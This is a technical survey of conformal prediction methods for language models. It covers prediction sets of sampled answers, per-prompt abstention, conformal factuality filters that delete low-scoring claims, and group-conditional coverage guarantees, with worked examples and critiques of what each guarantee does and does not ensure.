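Quach and colleagues tested their method on three tasks, with a budget of 20 draws and δ = 0.05. The models are small and old by today's standards.

| Task | Model | Rule for an acceptable answer | What the guarantee means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray reports | An image encoder with GPT-2 small, trained on about 176,000 X-rays | The CheXbert classifier gives the report the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report | Some report in the set agrees with the radiologist's on 14 machine-read labels |
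| News summaries | T5-XL, about 3 billion parameters, trained further on news | ROUGE-L of at least 0.35 against a human summary | Some summary shares enough words, in the same order, with one that a person wrote |
| TriviaQA questions | LLaMA-13B with 32 worked examples in the prompt | Exact match with a listed answer, ignoring case, articles and punctuation | Some answer is the same string as a listed one |

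The experiments used roughly 2,200 to 4,700 labelled calibration examples per task and averaged results over 100 random splits. The average failure rate on held-out prompts was often close to the target and never exceeded it. However, this average is a weak check of the guarantee because it does not show how many individual splits exceeded the target.

On TriviaQA, stopping based on the best quality score or the sum of the scores gave sets less than half as large as stopping after a fixed number of draws, averaged over the range of targets. On the two tasks with longer texts, stopping after a fixed number of draws gave sets of comparable size to the other two rules. Stopping based on the best quality score usually wasted the fewest draws.

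Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach give more informative absolute set sizes in *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (2024). They reran the method with 600 calibration examples and a tolerated failure rate of 30%. The sets contained on average 2.0 trivia answers (from Llama 2 7B), 6.7 news summaries or 14.4 X-ray reports. A radiologist would probably spend less time writing a report than reading 14 candidates that have a 30% chance of all being unacceptable.

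### When the admission function is too strict

An exact-match rule rejects some correct answers, such as those with a valid alternative spelling. Quach and colleagues prove that these errors don't invalidate the guarantee if the rule used in calibration is conservative, meaning that it never accepts an answer that the ideal judge would reject. Any set that contains an acceptable answer under the conservative rule also contains one that the ideal judge would accept, so the true failure rate is no higher than the calibrated one. However, a conservative rule leads to larger sets or more draws than necessary.

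The result requires all errors to go in one direction. Exact match on trivia probably comes close. The X-ray rule doesn't, because its labels don't record where in the lungs a finding is. In one published example, the radiologist described probable scarring at the top of both lungs and at the base of the left one. The rule accepted a sampled report that mentioned scarring only at the top of the right lung and called the rest of the lungs clear. Word overlap can also err both ways, since a summary with one wrong name may still share most of its words with the reference.

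### Error levels that no threshold can reach

Whatever the thresholds, the set can contain only answers the model has drawn. If p(x) is the chance that a single draw for prompt x is acceptable, the failure rate with at most K draws is at least the average of (1−p(X))ᴷ over prompts. Suppose p is 0.5 for half of the prompts, 0.1 for another 40%, and zero for the remaining 10%. The lowest possible failure rate is then 71% with one draw, 35% with five, 15% with 20 and 10% with 100. More draws cannot bring it below 10%, because the model never produces an acceptable answer for the last group.

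The target failure rate, α, is useful only within a limited range. The upper limit is the failure rate of the first answer alone, since a user who tolerates that much error needs no set. The lower limit is the failure rate when the system returns all K answers. Below that, Quach and colleagues' method finds no valid thresholds and returns nothing, so the guarantee does not become false. In their worked examples of X-ray reports and news summaries, they set α at 0.7, which guarantees an acceptable answer for only 30% of prompts.

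Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate the lower limit on α from the calibration data. They drew 20 answers per question from five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on six datasets. Coverage generally missed the target when α was below the estimated limit and met it when α was above. Sampling more answers per question lowered the limit, but by progressively smaller amounts.

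They estimate the lowest α that can pass as m/(n+1), where m is the number of the n calibration questions without any acceptable answer among the draws. This is slightly too low. Their threshold comes from conformal risk control, which treats the new question as one more failure, so the limit is (m+1)/(n+1). The difference is negligible with 2,000 calibration questions, as in their main experiments, but about one percentage point with 100.

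A method that keeps returning sets below the limit can fall far short of its nominal coverage. Azizi calibrated sets for a 90% target on all questions, including those whose reference answer never appeared among the 50 draws. For Qwen3-8B, the sets contained the reference answer on 81% of TriviaQA questions, 53% of PopQA questions and 37% of SimpleQA questions. These figures exactly match the share of questions in each dataset whose reference answer appeared among the draws. Across all the datasets, that share rose only from 61% for Qwen3-8B to 66% for the larger Qwen3-32B.

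Azizi's 1−α guarantee therefore applies only to questions whose reference answer is among the draws, and it requires calibration on such questions alone. A user cannot tell which questions these are. Azizi also trained a classifier to predict, from a question's wording and before any sampling, whether the draws would include the reference answer. Average coverage was 74% on the questions it picked out, compared with 65% overall, but still well short of 90%.

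### Admitting that the answer may be missing

To reach a stricter target, a method needs a way to abstain when it has no useful set. Conformal language modeling can abstain only on all prompts at once, when calibration yields no valid thresholds. Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression*, make the decision separately for each prompt. If each draw for prompt x has probability p(x) of being acceptable, the number of draws up to the first acceptable answer follows a geometric distribution. They train a separate model to estimate p(x) from the prompt, and use ln α / ln(1−p(x)), rounded up, as a first estimate of the draws needed. Split conformal prediction then adds a correction based on how far these estimates fell short on the calibration prompts. If the total exceeds the budget, the system abstains.

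They compared the two approaches on MATH, a set of competition problems, using GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. The model found a correct answer within 25 draws on about 85% of the problems. Conformal language modeling returned nothing for α below 0.2 and worked on every calibration set only from α = 0.25. It could not get its error rate down to the model's 15% failure rate, partly because its filters sometimes discard the correct answer. The best version of the new method, which estimates p(x) from the model's internal activations, gave valid sets at lower values of α.

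An abstention counts as a success, which changes what the guarantee means. If α = 0.05 and the model finds a correct answer on only 85% of problems, the system has to abstain on at least 10% of them. The guarantee is also marginal, with no δ, so Shahrokhi and colleagues adjusted α to make the comparison fair.

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) let a set contain the label "everything else", which stands for all answers the model has not produced. A set with this label covers the right answer automatically but gives the user little information, so the aim is to use the label rarely. They decide when to include it by estimating the missing mass, the probability that the next draw would be an answer not seen so far. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of answers that appeared exactly once, divided by the number of draws.

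Suppose ten draws give one answer six times, another twice and two others once each. The estimated missing mass is 2/10, or 20%. To estimate how much one more draw would reduce it, Noorani and colleagues double the number of answers seen exactly twice and divide by the square of the number of draws. Here that is 2/100, or two percentage points. The system stops sampling when this reduction becomes too small to justify another draw.

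On 300 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, with Mixtral-8x7B and a 95% coverage target, the newer method needed the special label in 16% of its sets. Conformal language modeling, given the same label and the same average number of draws, needed it in 70%. Measured coverage was 95% for the newer method and 93% for conformal language modeling, counting every set with the label as correct. Subtracting those sets leaves at least 79% of the newer method's sets that list the correct answer, compared with at least 23% for conformal language modeling. The theorem guarantees only the total coverage, including sets with the label, averaged over calibration sets and new prompts.

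The coverage guarantee holds even if the missing-mass estimate is poor. This matters because the estimate measures how varied the model's answers are, not whether they are right. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an estimated missing mass of zero. When Azizi used the estimate to detect questions whose reference answer was absent from the draws, it ranked a question with an absent answer above one with a present answer only 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

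### Fewer answers to label

Conformal language modeling requires checking whether each of the K answers to every calibration prompt is acceptable, at least when the answers are long and rarely repeat. With 600 X-rays and 20 draws each, that means checking 12,000 reports, which is practical for a classifier but not for a radiologist. Kladny and colleagues reduce the work by calibrating the steps separately, each on its own part of the data. They first calibrate how many answers to draw, then how strictly to filter out near-duplicates, then how strictly to filter out poor answers. At each step, checking can stop at the first acceptable answer.

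The final set contains an acceptable answer only if the draws include one and neither filter removes every acceptable answer, so the success probabilities of the steps multiply. For a total failure rate of 30%, three steps with equal failure rates may each fail about 11% of the time. On the X-ray task, the method needed an average of 4.2 verdicts per calibration example instead of 20, and its sets contained 7.4 reports instead of 14.4. It still failed to find usable thresholds in 20% of calibrations, compared with 24% for the original method.

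These gains come with a weaker, marginal guarantee. Kladny and colleagues give the conversion needed for a fair comparison. If a share 1−δ of calibration sets give coverage of at least 1−α, then coverage averaged over all calibration sets is at least (1−δ)(1−α). With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the original method therefore guarantees a marginal failure rate of at most 14.5%.

### The user still has to choose

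None of these sets indicates which of its answers is acceptable. If the patient asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a certain drug, a set containing both "yes" and "no" is useless, even though it certainly includes the right answer.

The coverage guarantee applies to the set as a whole, not to its highest-scoring answer. Li and colleagues correctly argue that a set is at least as usable as a single answer, because the user can always pick the most confident candidate, but that candidate may be unacceptable even when another in the set is acceptable. In one of Quach and colleagues' examples, the algorithm kept eight summaries of a news story about a boat that washed up after the 2011 tsunami in Japan. Only the last was acceptable under the ROUGE-L rule, and it had the second-lowest quality score of the eight.

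A set is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For code, Shahrokhi and colleagues count a set as successful if at least one program passes all the tests. A programmer who has the tests can run them to find that program, but a patient with a medical question has no equivalent test for finding the acceptable answer.

Quach and colleagues help somewhat by highlighting individual sentences, with a separate guarantee. A second scorer rates each sentence in the set, and a calibrated threshold decides which ones to highlight. With probability at least 1−δ over calibration sets, the chance that at least one highlighted sentence is wrong is no more than a second error level, chosen separately from α. Calibration uses sentences from all K draws, so this guarantee holds whatever thresholds the developer uses to build the set. The two guarantees hold together with probability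 at least 1−2δ.

In the experiments, a sentence counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score against a sentence in the reference was at least 0.4. For one X-ray, the highlighted text included a statement that the heart's outline was normal, but also "AP and lateral views of the chest", which only describes how the images were taken. For another X-ray, nothing passed the threshold.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method that returns a single answer. An external model rates each claim in an answer, given the claims before it, and the system multiplies the ratings. It then samples only from answers whose product reaches a calibrated threshold. Since some prompts may have no such answer, the system mixes a small probability β of abstaining into the language model's distribution before sampling. If β is 1% and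 only 1% of the language model's answers reach the threshold, the system abstains about half the time.

The theorem bounds the expected loss of the answer the user receives, counting abstentions as correct. This expectation averages over the calibration prompts, the answers sampled for them, the new prompt and the final draw. The exact version assumes that the developer knows how often the model's answers to each calibration prompt would reach any given threshold. In practice, the developer has to estimate this from a limited number of draws. The finite-sample guarantee then applies to sampling from a limited pool of draws, and extends to the model's full distribution only in the limit of many samples. In tests on short biographies and mathematics problems, the method kept its error close to the target and gave more useful answers than deleting doubtful claims from a finished text.

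## Removing doubtful claims: conformal factuality, 2024

A factuality filter splits the model's response into claims, deletes the doubtful ones and joins the rest into a single text. The patient who asks about ibuprofen gets one shorter reply instead of several to choose from. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to set the cut-off for deletion by split conformal prediction, which bounds how often a false claim remains in the reply.

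### A vague answer is a large prediction set

Split conformal prediction returns a set of answers, but a piece of text doesn't look like a set. Mohri and Hashimoto connect the two through entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky" entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", but the second statement doesn't entail the first.

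Let y* be the reference, a text that contains the truth about the prompt, and let y be the model's output. The output counts as correct if y* entails it. Now attach to y the set of all statements that entail it:

E(y) = {y′ : y′ entails y}.

By definition, y is correct exactly when y* belongs to E(y). Whether a text is correct is therefore the same question as whether a set covers the right answer, and split conformal prediction deals with the second question. Removing detail from the text enlarges the set:

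| Output | Statements that entail it | Is the reference among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln was born in Louisville, Kentucky | All that place his birth in Louisville | No |
| Lincoln was born in Kentucky | All that place his birth anywhere in Kentucky | Yes |
| Nothing at all | Every statement | Yes |

The empty output corresponds to returning every option in a multiple-choice exam, which is always correct but useless. The sets are far too large to write down, but the developer only needs to check whether the reference entails a given text, which avoids having to try every possible answer.

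For prompts without a reference answer, Mohri and Hashimoto suggest using "all facts accessible via Google" as the reference. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) restates their definition with a set of true claims as the reference, and a claim in the response may follow from several of them together.

### From claims to a threshold

The theory allows any way of making an output gradually less specific. Mohri and Hashimoto do it by deleting claims:

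1. Generate a response to each calibration prompt and split it into claims.
2. Score every claim, with a high score for one that is likely to be true.
3. Label every claim true or false against the reference.
4. For each response, find the lowest threshold above which only true claims survive. This is the score of its highest-scoring false claim. A response without false claims gets the lowest possible threshold, since nothing has to go.
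5. Sort these n thresholds from lowest to highest and take the k-th, where k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up. Call it q.
6. For a new prompt, generate, split and score a response in the same way, keep the claims that score above q, and merge them into running text.

In the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the responses, split them into claims and merged the claims that were kept, with a separate prompt for each task. Only the calibration responses need labels, one per claim. Without the shortcut in step 4, someone would have to judge a separate merged text for every possible threshold.

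### Nine responses worked by hand

In an invented example, a developer has nine labelled responses with scores between 0 and 1 and sets α = 0.2. Since 0.8 × 10 = 8, q is the eighth smallest of the nine thresholds.

| Response | Scores of true claims | Scores of false claims | Its own threshold | Claims kept at q = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 | none | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| B | 0.92, 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2 of 3 |
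| C | 0.88, 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 of 3 |
| D | 0.97, 0.85 | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 of 4 |
| E | 0.90, 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 of 3 |
| F | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 of 2 |
| G | 0.91, 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 2 of 3, one of them false |
| H | 0.94, 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1 of 3 |
| I | 0.89 | 0.66, 0.30 | 0.66 | 1 of 3 |

The thresholds in increasing order are 0, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.66, 0.72, 0.78 and 0.96, so q = 0.78. The filter deletes nine of the ten false claims and five of the 17 true ones. Only response A was free of errors before filtering, but all responses except G are free of errors afterwards.

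The false claim in H scores exactly 0.78, so the filter must keep only claims strictly above q. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) state the rule this way in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*. Mohri and Hashimoto also keep claims that score exactly at the threshold. This is harmless for a new response as long as no scores tie, and they add a little random noise to prevent ties.

The model then answers the patient's question with six claims, which score 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.82, 0.70 and 0.41. The filter keeps the first four. Whether all four are true depends on the unknown score of the reply's highest-scoring false claim. If the order of the ten responses is random, the new reply's own threshold is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. A false claim gets through only if that threshold ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 20%.

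Stricter targets remove most or all of the claims in this example. At α = 0.1, the one confident error in G raises q to 0.96, and only one of the 27 claims remains. At α = 0.05, the required rank is ten, but there are only nine responses, so the filter deletes everything. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which applies the filter to systems that search for documents in several stages, describes this as a trade-off between reliability and informativeness.

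Only the most convincing false claim in each response affects q. Longer responses are more likely to contain a convincing false claim, so calibrating on long biographies should give a higher threshold than calibrating on one-line answers, even if the same share of claims is false.

### The theorem and its two conditions

If the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, and α is at least 1/(n+1), then

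P(no retained claim is false) ≥ 1−α.

By the rank argument for split conformal prediction, the new response's own threshold is at most q with probability at least 1−α. The proof adds one step, which is that when this happens, every claim scoring above q is true by the definition of that threshold.

As in split conformal prediction, the probability that the output is correct is also at most 1−α + 1/(n+1), provided that scores don't tie and stricter thresholds only delete claims. Other ways of making a text less specific, such as having a model rewrite it, could introduce a new error at a stricter threshold. Mohri and Hashimoto therefore define a response's threshold as the lowest one at which the output is correct and stays correct at every higher threshold. With this definition, the lower bound holds even if a stricter threshold doesn't always make the output vaguer.

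The theorem bounds the probability that the filtered output contains at least one false claim. The guarantee is marginal because this probability averages over both the calibration set and the new prompt. The language model, the splitting and merging procedures, the scorer, α and n stay fixed. Annotators decide whether each claim is correct, and in the 2024 experiments Mohri and Hashimoto labeled the claims themselves.

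The first condition is that the strictest threshold gives an empty output and that an empty output counts as correct. Otherwise, a response containing only false claims would have no safe threshold. Because of this condition, the theorem covers any α down to 1/(n+1), however bad the model is, whereas conformal language modeling finds no valid thresholds when the model cannot produce enough acceptable answers. Users see a message instead of a blank page. When GPT-4's biography of a Colombian high jumper lost every claim, the system wrote that it was uncertain about the details and recommended a search engine. The guarantee is less useful the more often this happens.

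The second condition is that the reference must entail the merged text exactly when it entails every claim in it, so merging can neither add nor drop claims. GPT-4 did the merging with instructions to use only the claims provided, but the published examples contain additions. An answer about the actors in *Fast & Furious* gained the phrase "star-studded cast", which was not in the original response. In an algebra problem, the filter removed a wrong step and the final answer, and GPT-4 then combined the two remaining steps into a new line of working, which was correct but had not been scored.

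Mohri and Hashimoto measured factuality on the labelled claims, not on the merged text, so their results would not show errors introduced by merging. They offer an alternative that does not need the second condition. An annotator reads a text made from the highest-scoring claim, then one made from the top two, and so on until a text contains an error. This takes much more work, because a response with 20 claims may require reading 20 texts. They also suggest an easier safeguard, which is to show the retained claims next to the merged text so that users can compare them.

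### The sampled response belongs to the example

Mohri and Hashimoto state the theorem for pairs of a prompt and a reference, and treat the response as a function of the prompt. If the model samples its responses, the prompt and reference alone do not determine the threshold in step 4, so each exchangeable example must also include the response.

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) state the theorem for examples that each consist of a prompt, a response, the claims in it and their labels. The proof stays the same. The scores can be random too. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-4 wrote its responses at temperature 0, but the main scorer compared each claim with five further responses drawn at temperature 1.

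The guarantee applies to the first reply, not to one the user has selected. A patient who regenerates the answer until the filter leaves a long one is selecting for high-scoring claims, which the developer did not do during calibration. The selected replies could contain errors more often than α allows, for example if popular myths receive the highest scores.

### Tolerating a share of false claims

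Under the main theorem, one wrong date in a long biography counts as a failure. Mohri and Hashimoto also give a more lenient version, in which the developer chooses a share a, and an output passes if at least that share of its retained claims is true. Each response's own threshold is now the lowest one at which the output passes and continues to pass at every higher threshold. The rest of the procedure is unchanged, and the guarantee becomes

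P(at least a share a of the retained claims is true) ≥ 1−α.

(In the printed corollary, the formula for the quantile contains a where it needs α. The algorithm in the appendix has the right formula.)

The requirement about higher thresholds is needed because a stricter filter can lower the share of true claims, the same failure of monotonicity that complicates conformal risk control. Its drawback is visible in response G, where the highest-scoring claim is false. A very strict filter would keep only that claim, leaving nothing true in the output. G's own threshold therefore stays at 0.96 for every a above zero, even though two of its three claims are true.

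The gain from the lenient version depends on a and on the length of the responses. In the nine invented responses, a = 2/3 leaves q at 0.78, so there is no gain. With a = 1/2, q falls to 0.30 and the filter keeps 25 of the 27 claims, including eight false ones. In general, an output can contain one false claim only if it retains at least 1/(1−a) claims, which is ten for a = 0.9.

Mohri and Hashimoto tried a = 0.7 on biographies, 0.8 on mathematics problems and 0.9 on search queries. They found that the filter deleted fewer claims than before, but they describe the gains as small. The gain on search queries was probably small because many of the answers were a single sentence and could not contain ten claims.

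This guarantee limits how often an output falls short of the share a, but not how far short it falls, so the outputs that fail could be entirely false. Cherian and colleagues extend the approach to any loss that is zero for an empty output and never rises when the filter deletes a claim. They bound the probability that this loss exceeds a chosen limit. The number of false claims is such a loss, so a developer could allow one false claim per response, which would lower q to 0.20 in the example.

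### Fifty prompts from each of three datasets

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on GPT-4 in the winter of 2023–24, so the results are for an old model. They used the first 50 prompts from each of three datasets: FActScore (names of people for short biographies), Natural Questions (real Google queries), and MATH (competition problems). For MATH, the claims are steps in a solution. The main scorer, frequency scoring, had GPT-4 check how often the five extra responses supported each claim.

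The table gives the approximate share of responses with no false claims, before and after filtering. To measure how much text the filter deletes, the researchers calibrated the threshold on all prompts but one and applied it to the one left out.

| Dataset | Before filtering | After filtering | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25–30% | 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | about a quarter |
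| MATH | 75% | 90% | about a tenth |

"Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees" reports reaching 95% on MATH, but deleting only a tenth of the claims gave a smaller gain of about 15 points.

The starting figure for biographies can be low even when most of GPT-4's claims are true, because a biography counts as correct only if every claim in it is true. If a biography had ten claims and each had an independent 87% chance of being true, all ten would be true only 25% of the time. Raising the starting figure to 80% while keeping half the text was a substantial improvement for a model that Mohri and Hashimoto say "hallucinates aggressively" on this task.

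At α = 0.2, most biographies lost roughly half of their claims, so the filter did more than withhold the hard biographies and leave the easy ones alone. But the losses varied widely. The biography of a retired baseball pitcher lost little more than a sentence about his standing as a prospect, while a full paragraph about the architect Zelma Wilson shrank to "Zelma Wilson was an American architect." Mohri and Hashimoto could even out the losses by scoring each claim by its rank within its own response, but this deleted more claims overall.

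### What the 1,000 random splits can show

To check the theorem, Mohri and Hashimoto randomly split each set of 50 responses into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times. The average factuality on the test halves closely followed the target, and they describe this control as very tight.

This result was nearly certain in advance. For any 50 responses whose own thresholds all differ, the share of test responses that retain no false claim, averaged over every possible split into halves, is exactly k/26, by the same rank argument that proves the theorem. For α = 0.2 this is 21/26, or 80.8%, whether the scorer is excellent or random. The average can reveal a mistake in the code, but it can't show whether the guarantee would still hold if what people ask changed.

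The variation between splits is more informative. Mohri and Hashimoto report a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, which they discuss as variation over calibration sets and expect to shrink to zero as the calibration set grows. The Beta law describes such variation when the number of test examples is unlimited. With only 25, luck in the test half adds to it. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derived the exact distribution for a finite test set, called the Beta-binomial. With 25 calibration responses it gives:

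| α | Average factuality | Standard deviation, unlimited test set | Standard deviation, 25 test responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 92.3% | 5.1 points | 7.3 points |
| 0.15 | 88.5% | 6.1 points | 8.8 points |
| 0.20 | 80.8% | 7.6 points | 10.8 points |

The reported nine points fit the last column well. They overstate how much the filter's true factuality depends on the calibration set, which accounts for only five to eight points, but they do not reveal a flaw in the method. With 25 test responses, enlarging the calibration set would not reduce the measured spread below about six points for α = 0.1 and eight for α = 0.2.

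Five to eight points is still a lot for a developer who calibrates once. Mohri and Hashimoto present the small number of labelled examples as an advantage, and the marginal guarantee holds with 25 or 50. But Marques calculates that a developer needs at least 170 labelled responses for a 90% chance that the true factuality is within five points of an 80% target, and at least 4,326 for a margin of one point.

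### An answer can be true and still fail the user

The theorem applies only to the claims that remain after filtering. Suppose the reply about ibuprofen contains three true claims: that the drug relieves pain (score 0.95), that it can irritate the stomach (0.90), and that it can weaken the effect of blood-pressure medicine (0.74). At q = 0.78 the filter deletes the third claim, the only one that answered the patient's question. The output still counts as a success because the two remaining claims are true.

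*Beyond Precision* (2026) distinguishes factual precision, the extent to which evidence supports the claims in a long answer, from factual recall, the extent to which the answer covers the relevant facts. Conformal factuality guarantees a strict form of precision. Deleting claims can lower recall but never raise it, so a filter that meets its target may still create dangerous omissions, and it can't add a crucial fact that the original answer lacked.

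Retention is a poor substitute for recall because it gives every claim equal weight. One filtered answer in the 2024 experiments says that the basketball player Donovan Mitchell "is a person". Trivial claims like this are easy to retain and raise the average, while losing a drug warning lowers it no more than losing any other claim. Chen, Chen and colleagues instead measure whether an output contains enough correct information to recover the right answer. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) applies conformal methods to the loss of important content from a summary. A developer who needs to limit both false claims and lost content has to calibrate for both.

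The filter sometimes deletes a claim that only needed to be less precise. GPT-4 gave an exact date and place of birth for the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, and the filter removed both. "Born in the 1940s" might have been safe. The theorem permits such rewording. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrites claims at several levels of precision. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) also adjusts each claim separately, and cites evidence that less specific wording can work better than deletion in long answers.

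Deleting a claim can also change what readers infer from the remaining text. One of the MATH problems was to find the sum of all integers that satisfy |x| + 1 > 7 and |x + 1| ≤ 7. The solutions are −8 and −7, so the answer is −15. GPT-4 simplified both inequalities correctly, but then gave the solutions as −7 and 7 and their sum as 0. The filter removed the false claim that −7 and 7 are the solutions, but kept the simplified inequalities and the final statement that the sum of the integers −7 and 7 is 0. Every remaining sentence is true, but a student reading them would probably conclude that the answer is 0.

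## Guarantees for topics and groups instead of an overall average, from 2023

Suppose a factuality filter leaves no false claim in 95% of its replies to common questions, which make up 80% of all prompts, and in 70% of its replies to the rest. The average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the filter meets a 90% marginal guarantee. But a patient with an unusual question is six times as likely to get a reply containing a false claim as a patient with a common one (30% against 5%), even though both replies come with the same 90% guarantee.

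Existing filters show such gaps. Cherian and colleagues ran Mohri and Hashimoto's filter on biographies and found that it let errors through more often for people whose Wikipedia pages had few views, who were probably rare in the model's training data. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) give figures for similar biographies in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*. With a target of 80%, the filter's output was free of false claims for 85% of the most viewed people and 74% of the least viewed. On medical questions, the share was 84% where the risk of false claims was low and 73% where it was high.

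### Why no method can cover every prompt

A prompt-conditional guarantee would remove the problem, but Vovk's impossibility result rules it out for any method that makes no assumptions about the distribution and returns informative sets. Lei and Wasserman, and Barber and colleagues, proved other versions of that result. The argument compares two distributions that produce almost the same calibration data:

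1. Take a kind of prompt with a tiny probability ε, such as questions about one particular pair of drugs. Pick any candidate answer y, however absurd.
2. Construct a second distribution that is identical to the real one, except that y is always the right answer to these prompts.
3. A guarantee without assumptions must also hold under the second distribution. There, the set for such a prompt has to contain y with probability at least 1−α.
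4. The calibration data can differ between the two distributions only if at least one of the n calibration prompts is of the rare kind, which has a probability of at most nε. Otherwise the method has the same information in both cases and returns the same set.
5. Under the real distribution, the set must therefore contain y with probability at least 1−α−nε.

With α = 0.1, n = 1,000 and ε equal to one in a million, this comes to 89.9% for every y. On an exam with four options per question, the set for a rare question would contain about 3.6 options on average, the same as if the scores were random. Liu, Jung and colleagues (2025) note in *SpeedCP* that the set must have infinite expected length when the answer can be any real number.

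The same argument applies to a factuality filter. If the second distribution makes one claim in the reply false but leaves the text and scores unchanged, the filter has to delete that claim with probability at least 1−α. Unless the calibration set contains a prompt of the rare kind, the filter has to do the same under the real distribution. A filter with a 90% guarantee for every prompt would therefore have to delete each claim about 90% of the time on rare prompts, whether or not the claim is true.

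The proof depends on allowing any distribution, including one where a single pair of drugs behaves differently from every other pair. If error rates change gradually between similar prompts, a method can use data from those prompts to calibrate for a rare one, but the guarantee is then only approximate. In *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, Min, Peng and Zou (2026) divide the remaining error into three parts: errors in estimating the score, the limited amount of calibration data, and the mismatch between the scores used for calibration and those typical of the current prompt.

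### Demanding coverage for a chosen class of weightings

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, look for a goal between the overall average and the single prompt. They start from the fact that exact coverage of 1−α for every prompt is equivalent to

E[f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1−α))] = 0 for every function f,

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} equals 1 if the set contains the right answer and 0 otherwise. The function f gives each prompt a weight. If f is constant, the equation is ordinary marginal coverage. Requiring it for all functions is impossible for the reason above, so the developer chooses a class F of functions and requires it only for those. A non-negative f can also describe a change in the mix of prompts, in which prompts with a high weight become more common.

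Split conformal prediction uses one threshold for all prompts. The new method replaces it with a function g(X), fitted by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen quantile of the scores given the prompt X. The regression minimises the pinball loss, which for a threshold θ and a score S is (1−α)(S−θ) if S is above θ and α(θ−S) if S is below it. Raising θ slightly reduces the total loss at a rate of 1−α for each score above θ and increases it at a rate of α for each score below. With α = 0.1, these effects balance when nine scores lie below θ for every one above, so the best θ has 90% of the scores below it.

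The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose d features of a prompt, such as its topic or length. The class F consists of all weighted sums of these features.
2. Guess a value S for the unknown score of the new example.
3. Find the function g in F with the lowest total pinball loss over the n calibration examples and the new one, using the guessed score for the new one.
4. Include an answer in the set if its score, used as the guess, is no higher than the fitted threshold for the new prompt.

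Gibbs, Cherian and Candès also give an algorithm that avoids a separate regression for every possible score.

The proof looks at what happens at the minimum. Moving g slightly in the direction of any f in F cannot lower the total loss. If no score lies exactly on g, setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ f(Xᵢ) × (1{Sᵢ ≤ g(Xᵢ)} − (1−α)) = 0,

where the sum runs over all n+1 examples. The regression treats the new example like the others, so by exchangeability its term has the same expected value as every other term, which must be zero. In practice some scores do lie exactly on g, which pushes coverage slightly above the target. A random choice in these borderline cases makes it exact.

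Ordinary quantile regression leaves out the new example, so it loses this symmetry. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, its coverage fell notably short of the 90% target when there were 5 to 10 features for every 100 calibration examples, while the version that includes the new example stayed close to 90%.

### Groups as a special case

Now let f equal 1 for prompts in a group G and 0 for all others. The equation becomes

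P(Y ∈ C(X) and X ∈ G) = (1−α) × P(X ∈ G),

and dividing by P(X ∈ G) gives P(Y ∈ C(X), given X ∈ G) = 1−α. With one such function for each group among the features, the guarantee holds for all the groups, even if they overlap. Without the random choice, coverage in each group is at least 1−α. If scores do not tie, it exceeds 1−α by at most m/((n+1) × P(X ∈ G)), where m is the number of groups.

This group-conditional guarantee bounds the probability that the set leaves out the right answer to a prompt from the group. This probability is an average over calibration sets and new prompts in that group. Whoever supplies the labels decides which answers are right. The model, the scorer, the list of groups, α and n stay fixed.

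When the groups do not overlap, a simpler method called Mondrian conformal prediction can calibrate each group on its own examples. In the opening example, it would tighten the threshold for unusual questions and loosen it for common ones until both reached 90%. The regression is needed when groups overlap, as when a question concerns both a drug interaction and a child.

The developer must choose the groups before seeing the calibration labels, and must be able to assign a new prompt to its groups without knowing the right answer. Even then, a guarantee for two groups does not extend to the prompts they share. Suppose half of all questions concern interactions, half concern children, and the four combinations are equally common:

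| | About a child | About an adult |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 80% | 100% |
| Other question | 100% | 80% |

Every row and column averages 90%, but the rate for parents asking about a child's drug interaction is 80%. Adding that combination as a group solves this case, but ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, and few calibration sets have enough examples for so many groups.

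Each group needs its own supply of examples because the Beta law for split conformal prediction applies within it. For α = 0.1 and groups calibrated separately, it gives:

| Calibration examples in the group | Threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage in the group is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9th smallest score | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 13% |
| 20 | 19th smallest | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 7% |
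| 50 | 46th smallest | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 1.8% |
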